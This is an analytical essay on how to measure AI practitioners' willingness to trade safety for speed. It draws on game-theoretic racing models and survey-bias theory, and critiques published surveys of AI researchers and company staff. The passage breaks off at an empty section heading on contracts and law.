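# Measuring AI practitioners' real willingness to trade safety for speed

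## What willingness to trade safety for speed means, and why people may misreport it

AI practitioners are the academics, company employees and executives who research, build or direct the building of AI systems. Some work for frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which develop the most capable general models and compete to release them first. Social scientists have surveyed practitioners since at least 2016, and respondents commonly say that safety deserves more priority than it gets. Their answers do not show how much speed they would give up for it, which matters for any agreement among companies to slow down. Such an agreement would meet little resistance inside the companies if practitioners would accept delay once their rivals did, but a great deal if they would not act on their stated concern.

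### The trade-off in concrete choices

A decision trades safety for speed when it speeds up a model's release and raises the chance that the model does serious harm. For example, a company can shorten testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* relays a Financial Times report that testers had six months with OpenAI's GPT-4 but only days with a later model, o3. A manager can move engineers from looking for dangerous behaviour to finishing the product. An executive can release a model on the announced date even though testers have found a way to make it help with cyberattacks, and postpone the fix until the following month.

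Each of these choices trades safety for speed at some rate. Suppose four more weeks of testing would cut the chance of a serious incident from 2 percent to 1 percent. Anyone who releases now accepts an extra percentage point of risk to save four weeks. Everyone would trade at some rate, since nobody would hold a model back for ten years to remove a one-in-a-billion danger. "Would you trade safety for speed?" is therefore a poor question, because everyone who answers honestly will say yes. Questions about the rate are more informative, and they have to specify both the delay and the risk.

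Surveys and the commentary on them tend to confuse four things. The first is a general attitude, such as "safety research should have more priority", which requires no sacrifice and mentions no quantity. The second is a preference between specific trade-offs, such as a release in March after two weeks of testing or a release in June after fourteen. The third is a preference that also depends on what competitors do. A practitioner may reject a unilateral slowdown, in which one company goes slower whatever the others do, but welcome a coordinated slowdown, in which all or most companies go slower together. The fourth is conduct, or what people do, which differs by rank. Executives set release dates, while most employees act through where they work, what they sign and whether they leave.

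Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, which are inferred from what they actually choose. Revealed preferences can mislead too, because choices depend on the options available as well as on what the person wants. An engineer who thinks her company ships too early may stay because she needs the salary or the visa, or because she thinks her replacement would care less about safety.

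At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said a slightly slower pace might be good, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also said he would prefer to go slower. Both added that they could not do it alone, and Amodei pointed to the difficulty of an enforceable agreement. They expressed an attitude toward slowing down and a preference that depends on rivals, but neither said how many months his own company would give up, or for what reduction in risk.

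### A two-company game

A small model shows exactly how a company's choice depends on its rival's. Two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race. The payoffs reflect everything a company's leaders care about, including profit, benefits to the world and the danger of a catastrophe. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
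| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 2 by racing. Racing is better by one point in both cases, so A should expect to do better by racing whatever it believes about B. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI companies in July 2026.

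Suppose a survey researcher asks an executive of company A, who has these payoffs, whether they would like both companies to slow down. The truthful answer is yes, because the payoff would be 3 instead of 2. The researcher then asks whether company A should slow down alone. If B is racing, the truthful answer is no, because A's payoff would fall from 2 to 1. An outsider who hears the first answer and then watches the company race may suspect hypocrisy, but an entirely honest executive would say and do the same things.

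Many employees of frontier AI companies say that competition makes it hard to slow down alone. In July 2026, staff of these companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement refers to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub copy of the signatory list made on 28 July, includes public comments from 70 signatories. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Dylan Moore of OpenAI supported tools for pacing but did not want the United States to slow while its competitors advanced.

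The game does not show that any particular executive is sincere, though. An executive who would rather see both companies race than both slow down can still tell a survey that he favours a coordinated slowdown, and he risks nothing by saying so as long as he thinks coordination unlikely. His company will race, but so will the honest executive's, so racing does not distinguish them. Actions that make coordination more or less likely can be better evidence, because the honest executive gains from an agreement and the other one loses. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), made this kind of argument when he accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Amodei (2026) makes a similar division among his own proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic commits on its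 own to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which would help others verify any later promise to slow down, while common limits on the rate of progress depend on the rest of the industry and on governments.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute payoffs like these. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) They present nearly the same table, with 0 instead of 1 for the side that slows alone, as what advocates of racing believe. They argue that it is wrong because racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the winner too, victory may not bring the dominance that makes it attractive, and one side's racing makes the other side likelier to race. If they are right, the 4 that A gets for racing while B slows is too high. If that payoff were 2.5, racing would no longer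 be A's best choice in every case. A would do best by slowing if B slows and by racing if B races. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2*p* from slowing and 2 + 0.5*p* from racing, so slowing is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Two executives with the same values and the same view of the dangers could then give opposite answers about their own company because one trusts the rival to slow and the other does not.

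Real companies also interact more than once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. There is no danger as long as the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the risk tends to grow with the distance. The paper compares permanent racing with pacing, in which the leading firm stops at some distance above the threshold and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, and lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. At intermediate levels of risk, both are. If a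 firm can hide its progress for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes defecting more profitable. A practitioner's refusal to slow down may therefore reflect doubt about what rivals are hiding rather than indifference to safety. The firms in the model care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted society's losses.

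### Speed as a sincere good

So far both companies would rather slow down together than race together. Some practitioners don't favor even a joint slowdown, and researchers who treat every preference for speed as a lapse of conscience will misinterpret their survey answers.

One reason people give for favoring speed is that the benefits come sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and he expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. For someone who believes this, a year's delay means that people die who could have been cured. Another reason, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out before arguing against racing, is that safety research may depend on capable models. Researchers learn more from studying a strong system than a weak one, and can use a strong system to do some of the research, so slowing model development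 would slow safety work too. Amodei uses a version of this argument to explain why he changed his mind. He says a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn so little from the models of the day about the dangers of later ones, but by September 2026 he thought an extra year or two would be very valuable. The same person can therefore oppose a slowdown in one survey and support it in the next without any change in how much he cares about safety.

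The third reason is that it matters who is in front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful company at the frontier raises other companies' safety standards, because they copy its methods and compete with it for staff who value safety. He also wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He concedes "a real tension" because a company has more influence when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that if even the best company's standards fall far short, racing on capability to start a race on safety is a bad trade, and that a company can set an example from second place. They disagree about facts and forecasts, and both could be sincere.

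Practitioners can disagree about slowing down solely because they estimate the chance of disaster differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race in which two careful players earn 1 point each per round and two reckless players earn 2 each. Before accounting for disaster, mutual racing is therefore better, a situation game theorists call Deadlock. But recklessness also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole race, two careful players can expect 59 points each, and two reckless players 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the chance of losing everything. These are equal when *p* is about 13 percent. A practitioner who puts *p* at 5 percent expects 64.6 points from mutual racing and would sincerely turn down a coordinated slowdown, while one who puts it at 20 percent expects 54.4 and would sincerely ask for one.

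It is also comfortable for employees to believe that their own company should stay ahead. That does not make the belief false or insincere, but some may hold it because they need to.

### Managing impressions and deceiving oneself

Social desirability bias is the difference between what people report about themselves and what is true, caused by some answers looking better to an audience. *Two-component models of socially desirable responding* (Delroy Paulhus, 1984) divides it into impression management, in which people deliberately shade the truth for others, and self-deception, in which they honestly report a flattering belief. Paulhus compared people's scores when their answers were anonymous and when they were public, and the scales most closely tied to impression management rose most when answers were public.

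Better anonymity can correct only part of the bias. It can help when an AI executive privately thinks a test period was too short but tells an interviewer it was long enough, which is impression management. But an executive who has convinced himself that the period was long enough will give the same answer in an anonymous survey.

Paulhus Lab's *Socially Desirable Responding* summarises later work by the same group, which classifies responses by both the degree of awareness involved and the kind of image people present. Agentic self-presentation means trying to look capable and strong, while communal self-presentation means trying to look good and considerate. These could easily distort AI practitioners' answers in different ways. An engineer may overstate how much delay she would accept for safety to look considerate, or overstate her confidence that her team can move fast without breaking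 anything to look capable.

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, find the usual term too narrow, since a respondent may fear dismissal or prison and not just embarrassment, and speak of "sensitivity bias" instead. The older name remains the common one. They expect misreporting if and only if four conditions hold together:

1. The respondent has an audience in mind, which may be a person, an organisation or the respondent's own self.
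2. The respondent believes that this audience can work out the answer, exactly or approximately.
3. The respondent has a belief about which answer the audience prefers.
4. The respondent expects a cost, to himself or to others, for failing to give it.

If one condition is not met, a direct question, which openly asks people about their own views or conduct, may work well enough. The bias is also easy to overestimate. In a review of thirty years of studies, it was typically smaller than 10 percentage points.

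The conditions concern what respondents believe, so a promise of confidentiality works only on those who trust it. The fourth condition also covers harm to a group. For example, an employee who is certain that nobody will trace her answers may still soften them if she expects the researchers to publish results for each company and doesn't want to embarrass her own.

### Four audiences

AI practitioners' most likely audiences, other than themselves, are the public, their employers, their colleagues and regulators. The table gives a reasoned guess for each, which only data could confirm.

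| Audience | How it might learn the answer | Answer it may favour | Cost of the other answer | Likely effect on reported concern for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Published results, press interviews | Caution | Looking reckless; distrust of the company | Inflates it |
| Employer | Internal surveys, leaks, job titles that identify a respondent | Caution in some companies, speed in others | A missed promotion, a lost job | Either |
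| Colleagues | Conversation, signatures, results by team | Whatever the team believes | Ridicule, exclusion | Either |
| Regulator or government | Published results, testimony | Caution from an agency that writes safety rules, speed from a government that fears a foreign rival | Stricter rules, lost favour | Either |

Practitioners probably express more concern when the public will read their answers, because few people want to be seen as willing to risk strangers' lives. Warnings of danger can also serve as advertising, since a technology that might end the world sounds powerful. But expressing concern publicly can draw criticism too. Amodei reports that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of both hype and "doomerism".

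Employers can lead people to understate or overstate their concern about safety. Where managers push for early releases, an employee has reason to keep doubts about testing to himself, and Blair and colleagues mention employers as an audience with special means of retaliation. Overstatement can happen in hiring. Amodei says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Mowshowitz points out that a candidate who wants the job knows that cultural fit counts, so he cites the practice, and the rival company gets an exaggerated idea of how much such practices matter to recruits. In terms of the four conditions, the hiring company is the audience, it hears the answer directly, the candidate knows which answer it prefers, and he stands to lose the job if he gives a different one.

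How colleagues react to someone's stated views on AI risk depends heavily on the team. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that neither his company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as intended), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Either the statement did little harm to Hubinger's standing among his colleagues or he was willing to accept the harm. An engineer who has the same estimate but works on a team that laughs at such numbers might well report a lower one in a survey.

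Governments can influence what executives say about risk in either direction. Executives may play down a danger to regulators if they fear strict rules, or play it up if they expect the rules to burden smaller competitors more than their own company. Critics mean the latter when they accuse AI companies of regulatory capture. Officials also have their own preferences about speed. "We can't pause," the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that same September, "because the Chinese won't pause." A company that depends on the goodwill of such a government has a reason to sound keener on speed than its staff are.

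Because the direction of misreporting varies, the errors can offset one another. Blair and colleagues define the bias as the share of people who report a trait minus the share who truly have it. Suppose 60 percent of a group of employees would truly accept a three-month delay at their own company. If a quarter of the other 40 percent falsely say they would, to look responsible, the survey result is 70 percent, a bias of plus 10 points. If instead a quarter of the willing 60 percent conceal it, to look loyal, the result is 45 percent, a bias of minus 15 points. If both happen, the result is 55 percent, which is only 5 points off even though one respondent in four has misreported. Any comparison between those who report being willing and those who don't would be badly wrong.

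The definition also assumes that each respondent has a true answer to conceal. Many practitioners may never have considered how many weeks of delay they would accept for a given reduction in risk. Those who haven't will make up an answer when surveyed, and guaranteeing secrecy won't make that answer a settled preference.

### Four ordinary sources of survey error

Besides misreporting, these surveys face problems common to all surveys, such as choosing whom to ask. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for example, surveyed researchers with papers at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, so its results provide little information about executives or about engineers who do not publish.

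Nonresponse occurs when some of those people do not answer, and it produces nonresponse bias if they differ from the people who do. In that survey, 524 of the 3,030 researchers contacted, or 17 percent, completed at least part of the questionnaire. Suppose 70 percent of the 524 had endorsed some statement about safety. The true share among all 3,030 could then be anywhere from 12 percent, if every nonrespondent disagreed, to 95 percent, if every nonrespondent agreed. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires information about the nonrespondents.

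People's answers to a survey question depend on its wording as well as its subject. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) lists the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of one's view, and the effect of question order. Questions about AI are also difficult to word because "slowing down" has no fixed meaning. Among the signatories of the July statement, Grace Atwood of Anthropic said that to her it meant moving more of the industry's effort into safety research, without slowing research and development. Her colleague Jeremy Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet and wanted only the option to slow down. A survey that asked both whether they favoured a slowdown could record the same answer from each, even though they understood the question differently.

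The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers drew many random samples of the same size. For a share *s* among *n* respondents to a direct question, it is roughly the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, or 2.2 percentage points for 50 percent of 524 people. A larger sample reduces the standard error but not the errors caused by sampling the wrong people, nonresponse, loose wording, or respondents answering with an audience in mind. A very large survey can therefore be wrong by 15 percentage points even when its standard error is less than one point.

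## Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers who publish are the easiest AI practitioners to survey, because their names and email addresses appear on their papers. Much of the evidence on what practitioners think about safety therefore comes from them. Most are academics, and few have had to decide whether to postpone a product.

### Who answered, and when

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round of a survey series that began in 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues emailed people who had published at any of six leading venues the year before and offered them $50 each. The journal version appeared in October 2025, two years after the survey. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2019 survey that followed the series' original sampling method and offered one respondent in ten a $250 gift card.

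For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed a broader group. They wrote to randomly selected people who had posted AI papers on the preprint server arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. They did not pay respondents. They also summarise a survey by Bao and colleagues (2025), who took a similar approach using the Web of Science database.

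Three other surveys recruited differently. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts living in the United States who had spoken or published at one of 21 conferences, some of them trade events. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its own community for a report on the future of the field. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contacted mainly NeurIPS conference authors, along with doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from a fellowship he belonged to.

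| Survey | When people answered | Invited | Answers analysed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* | 16 September–13 October 2019 | 3,030 | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues | 5–24 October 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 20 June–22 July 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Pew Research Center | 14 August–31 October 2024 | 7,933 | 1,013 | 13% |
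| AAAI | Before March 2025 | – | 475 | – |
| Field | Before publication in 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 10% |
| Bao and colleagues | Before publication in October 2025 | – | 2,352 | 8% |

The evidence is older than the publication dates suggest. The March 2026 paper reports answers from the summer of 2024. Opinions in this field can change quickly. In the 2022 round of the series, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060, and in the 2023 round that date moved up to 2047. Like Amodei, researchers may have changed their minds about slowing down since 2023, in either direction.

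### More priority for safety research

The best-known result is that 70 percent of surveyed researchers want more priority for safety research, compared with 68 percent in 2022 and 49 percent in 2016. Grace and colleagues asked 1,329 respondents, "How much should society prioritize AI safety research ..." The 70 percent are those who picked one of the two "more" answers on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". In the 2019 survey, 68 percent chose "more" or "much more" on a similar question, which named the tech industry, the academic field and governments as examples of who might do the prioritising.

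The two surveys defined safety research differently. The 2019 survey described it as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what the operator intends. Any company would want those qualities in a product, so respondents could have supported the research simply as good engineering. The 2023 survey ruled this out by defining safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing risks rather than improving what systems can do. Support was just as high, so the looser definition probably does not explain the 2019 result.

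However, neither question measures a trade-off. A researcher who answers "more" gives up nothing, and the wording doesn't specify what anyone else would give up. The money could come from a new government grant, advertising budgets or the researcher's own project, and respondents can assume whichever source they mind least. The answer "more" therefore doesn't distinguish people who would delay a model by a year for safety from people who wouldn't delay it by a day.

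Dishonesty is probably a smaller problem here. Academics who fill in an online form after being promised anonymised results have little reason to fear that anyone will trace their answers. The 2019 survey team withheld the individual-level data because the field is small enough for readers to identify respondents. The 70 percent figure may well reflect honest answers to a question that didn't require respondents to give anything up.

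Support looks different when a question forces a comparison. Grace and colleagues also showed respondents an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for, not what they want. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But in the next question, respondents did not generally rate working on it today as more valuable than working on other problems in AI. A majority also considered the problem harder than most, so some may have thought it too early to make progress. Still, respondents could call the problem important without giving other problems lower priority.

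One question in the 2019 survey specified what a safety policy would require of researchers. Under "pre-publication review", the lead and senior authors would spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing work with some chance of harmful effects, and might then withhold part of it. Respondents said whether research institutions should adopt the policy, "taking into account the cost (e.g., in terms of researcher time)". Twenty percent agreed strongly and 39 percent somewhat. This is better evidence of willingness to give something up for safety than the 68 percent figure, although the only certain sacrifice is an hour or so of discussion. Because the two questions concern different policies, the drop from 68 to 59 percent does not show how many people were put off by these demands.

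The same survey also covered a much larger personal sacrifice, but for a different cause. Researchers who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and fire on targets without further human input, were asked what they would do if their organisation took up such work. Of all researchers in the survey, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Threatening to resign is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but the survey combined the two in one answer. The situation was also hypothetical for most respondents. Still, the format would work well for studying the trade-off between safety and speed if the question were about an employer that releases a model after too little testing.

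Field came close to measuring the trade-off by asking respondents whether they agreed that "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time". Only 17 percent agreed, and respondents from industry disagreed more firmly on average than academics did. But the statement makes two claims. Someone who thinks safety work slows progress and is worth the delay has to disagree because of the second claim, and so gives the same answer as someone who thinks safety work causes no delay. The industry average is also based on very few people, since the reported percentages and averages are consistent with a group of 14.

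### Faster or slower

Grace and colleagues asked about pace directly in 2023. They wanted to know "what rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and told them to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". The answers were spread widely:

| Preferred pace | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
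| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

The instruction makes this a question about a coordinated slowdown, so respondents could prefer a slower pace without imagining that they would fall behind a rival. Even so, only 35 percent preferred slower progress, and 39 percent preferred faster progress.

Of the respondents, 70 percent want safety research to have more priority, but only 35 percent want AI to progress more slowly. So at most 35 percent can want both, and at least 35 percent want more safety research without slower progress. These figures carry a few points of sampling error because the two questions went to random subsets of respondents. Reading the 70 percent as support for slowing down therefore overstates that support by a factor of two or more.

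The question on pace does not specify how much slower "somewhat slower" is, so it could mean a delay of a month or of several years. Nor does it mention any reduction in risk that the delay would bring. It asks which pace would make people feel optimistic, which may differ from the pace they would vote for or accept in their own work. It also covers only a change of speed by all projects together, so it cannot identify researchers who would slow down if others did but not alone. Asking a random half of the respondents about a slowdown only at their own institution would have shown how much their answers depend on competitors.

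Other surveys suggest that researchers' views on pace follow from their views on what AI is and how dangerous it might be. Field asked when "we" should build AGI, with answers from "never" to as fast as possible. The safety researchers in his small sample mostly chose "eventually, but not soon", while industry respondents were more divided. People who wanted AGI soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and those who never wanted it tended to disagree. O’Donovan and colleagues found that researchers who consider AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These are correlations, so believing that AI is easy to control may lead people to favour speed, or people who favour speed for other reasons may find the belief convenient. If the belief comes first, much of the disagreement about pace is about facts.

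One question in the AAAI survey did make respondents choose. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 percent gave priority to designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23 percent to pursuing AGI directly. But the word "acceptable" makes the first option easy to endorse, since hardly anyone favours an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits. Even an executive who releases a model after a week of testing would presumably call its balance acceptable.

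### Rules and regulators

Questions about regulation come closer to measuring a trade-off, since rules can delay products, but these surveys left the rules vague. O'Donovan and colleagues report that both the public and the experts in the Pew survey wanted more regulation, although Pew Research Center (2025) found the experts more likely than the public to expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. In the AAAI survey, about 61 percent chose regulation as a way to make AI safer, behind education at 74 percent and technical research at 72 percent. Respondents could choose several options, so they could support regulation without giving up anything else. The exact percentages are also consistent with a base of 160 people, which suggests that only about a third of the 475 respondents answered the questions on ethics and safety. Those who did were probably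 more interested in the subject than the rest.

Support for restrictions can fall when a survey question specifies who would impose them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers about AI that might have feelings or perceptions of its own. Sixty-eight percent agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, but only 41 percent agreed that governments should regulate such systems now, while 40 percent disagreed. Few rejected regulation forever, and few wanted a ban. The subject is narrower than AI safety in general, and researchers might answer differently about other risks, such as cyberattacks. Still, the 27-point gap between support for voluntary safeguards and support for government rules suggests that general support for safety does not imply support for any particular restriction.

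### Three percent and fifty percent

Two survey results seem to contradict each other. O'Donovan and colleagues asked, in an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, the danger that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded.

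These two results are compatible. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent may well name false information as her greatest worry, because she is certain that AI is already spreading it and she sees it every day. She would then count among the 38 to 51 percent but not among the 3.4 percent.

The 2023 survey that produced the high extinction figures also contains evidence that many respondents think this way. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years, and respondents were more concerned about nearer and more familiar harms. Eighty-six percent considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, the highest figure for any of the eleven. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who called it an extreme concern.

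The way answers were coded lowered the 3.4 percent figure somewhat. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written answers into 51 categories, and even the largest, malicious use, reached only 10.6 percent. Four smaller categories are close to existential risk: alignment and control (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Adding these to the 3.4 percent gives 12 percent. Because an answer could fall into up to three categories, the share of people who named at least one of these worries is between 4 and 12 percent. Even the upper figure, about three and a half times the original 3.4 percent, is a small minority.

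The wording of the extinction questions may have raised the other figures. A respondent who sees extinction named next to a box for a percentage may hesitate to write 0.1, and 5 and 10 are convenient round numbers. Forty-seven percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to AI advances causing extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, and 51 percent did when asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. The second danger is one form of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, and the 4-point gap could be chance, but the respondents do not appear to have calculated very precisely.

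Neither result shows how long researchers would be willing to wait for safer AI. Only 35 percent of respondents wanted slower progress, so at least some of those who saw a 10 percent chance of extinction did not want it. They may have expected benefits large enough to justify the risk, since 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, the largest group of scientists, about 41 percent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Someone with that outlook could be alarmed by AI and still impatient for it, which questions about worry alone would not reveal.

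### The dispute over framing and funding

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the framing of the 2023 survey undermines its findings. They object that treating researchers as experts with special access to the future, and asking them for probabilities of extinction, hid how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also point out that AI Impacts, which produced the survey series, focuses on existential risk. Grace and colleagues name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as their funders, and both support work on catastrophic risks from AI. Open Philanthropy also helped to fund the 2019 survey.

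The objection to probabilities has some force, and the best evidence for it comes from the survey itself. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would have a given chance of being feasible, and the other half gave the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. The first group's answers implied an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied an even chance within 34 years. The combined forecast was 2047 when the question was about all tasks and 2116 when it was about automating all occupations. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that such effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also describe another team's experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was worded.

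Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts on AI, not on forecasting, and that nobody should treat the predictions as a reliable guide to the truth, though they are one useful piece of evidence among several. They gave random groups different wordings to find out how much wording matters, and they published the differences. The two teams disagree less on this point than the criticism suggests.

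The criticism is also limited to forecasts, so it doesn't apply to the questions about safety research and preferred pace. Open questions aren't neutral either. When people answer "What one thing most worries you about AI?", they tend to give whatever comes to mind first, and their other worries go unrecorded. O'Donovan and colleagues also have a position of their own, which is that policymakers should deal with harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. Each team chose a question likely to bring out the kind of risk it considers neglected.

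Funding and reputation could also bias a survey by attracting people who already share the organisers' concerns. To guard against this, Grace and colleagues described the topic in their invitations only as the future of AI progress, and they offered the $50 after a trial showed that payment raised the response rate. They then used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66 percent as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond. Most of these characteristics had no clear relation to what respondents thought about the arrival or effects of advanced AI.

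The team also argued that committed campaigners cannot have made up most of the sample, because only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people.

These checks make a large bias less likely but do not rule out a moderate one. Two academics of the same age, sex and citation count can hold opposite views about AI risk, and the more worried one may be more willing to answer. Nobody knows what share of nonrespondents had thought a great deal about AI risk. If it was 3 percent, such people were about two and a half times as common in the sample as among everyone invited. That would matter because those who had thought more about AI risk thought extremely bad outcomes more likely. The invitations also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys in the series, so recipients could easily have found out what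 the survey was about.

### The people who did not answer

O'Donovan and colleagues have the largest sample and the lowest response rate. They invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts the 7,595 who started the survey. Only 5,318 (5.3 percent) completed it, and the analysis covers 4,260 (4.3 percent). Some people don't respond because they have changed jobs and their old email addresses no longer work. In the 2023 survey, 8 percent of the emails bounced or failed, and Grace and colleagues excluded those addresses when they calculated their 15 percent response rate.

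Of the 99,516 people invited, 3,718 (3.7 percent) wrote an answer, and 3.4 percent of those named existential risk. The share of everyone invited who would have named it could therefore be anywhere from 0.1 percent, if none of the others would have, to 96.4 percent, if all of them would. These worst-case limits are even wider than those for the 2019 survey.

The true figure is almost certainly far from both bounds. To reach the upper bound, all of the nearly 96,000 people who did not answer would have to name the same worry, although hardly any of those who answered did. Differences between groups within the sample were much smaller. About 5 percent of those who consider AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who do not. Eight percent of women named bias, compared with 4 percent of men. Respondents in firms and universities differed by only 2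 or 3 percentage points in how often they named hype, jobs and the environment.

A more realistic assumption is that nonrespondents were between a third as likely and three times as likely as respondents to name existential risk. The share among everyone invited would then be between about 1 and 10 percent. The factor of three is a judgement, but for a third of all researchers to worry most about extinction, nonrespondents would have to be ten times as likely as respondents to do so.

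It is also somewhat reassuring that the share of respondents wanting more priority for safety research was similar across separate surveys, at 68 percent in 2019, 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023, even though the samples and incentives changed. This is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same kinds of people may ignore every survey. Academics were overrepresented in the 2019 survey, making up 80 percent of respondents but 68 percent of a sample of nonrespondents.

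Who was invited and where they worked matter even more when a survey measures the trade-off between safety and speed. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 77 percent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The other 23 percent, about 980 people, include government staff and employees of companies, many of which build no frontier models. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers to become harder to reach as more of the work moves into companies with reasons to keep it secret.

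## Surveys of AI company employees and executives

Employees and executives of frontier AI companies decide how long testing lasts and when a model goes on sale, but they are much harder to survey than academics. The companies publish no staff lists, so nobody outside can draw a random sample of their engineers. Karl Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin nonprofit that supports employees who want to report dangers. He estimated that only "a few thousand" people worldwide are in a position to notice the most serious problems, in a podcast interview for The Cognitive Revolution titled *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. Secrecy inside the companies also limits what each employee knows. Koch's interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described a former OpenAI employee's account of often being unable to tell the colleague next to him what he was working on.

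There are even fewer executives to survey. Suppose six companies each have ten people with real influence over release dates. If 15 percent of them responded, as in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the researchers would hear from nine people. They also could not publish the answers by company and role without identifying respondents, because a company has only one head of research.

### Contracts, equity and the law

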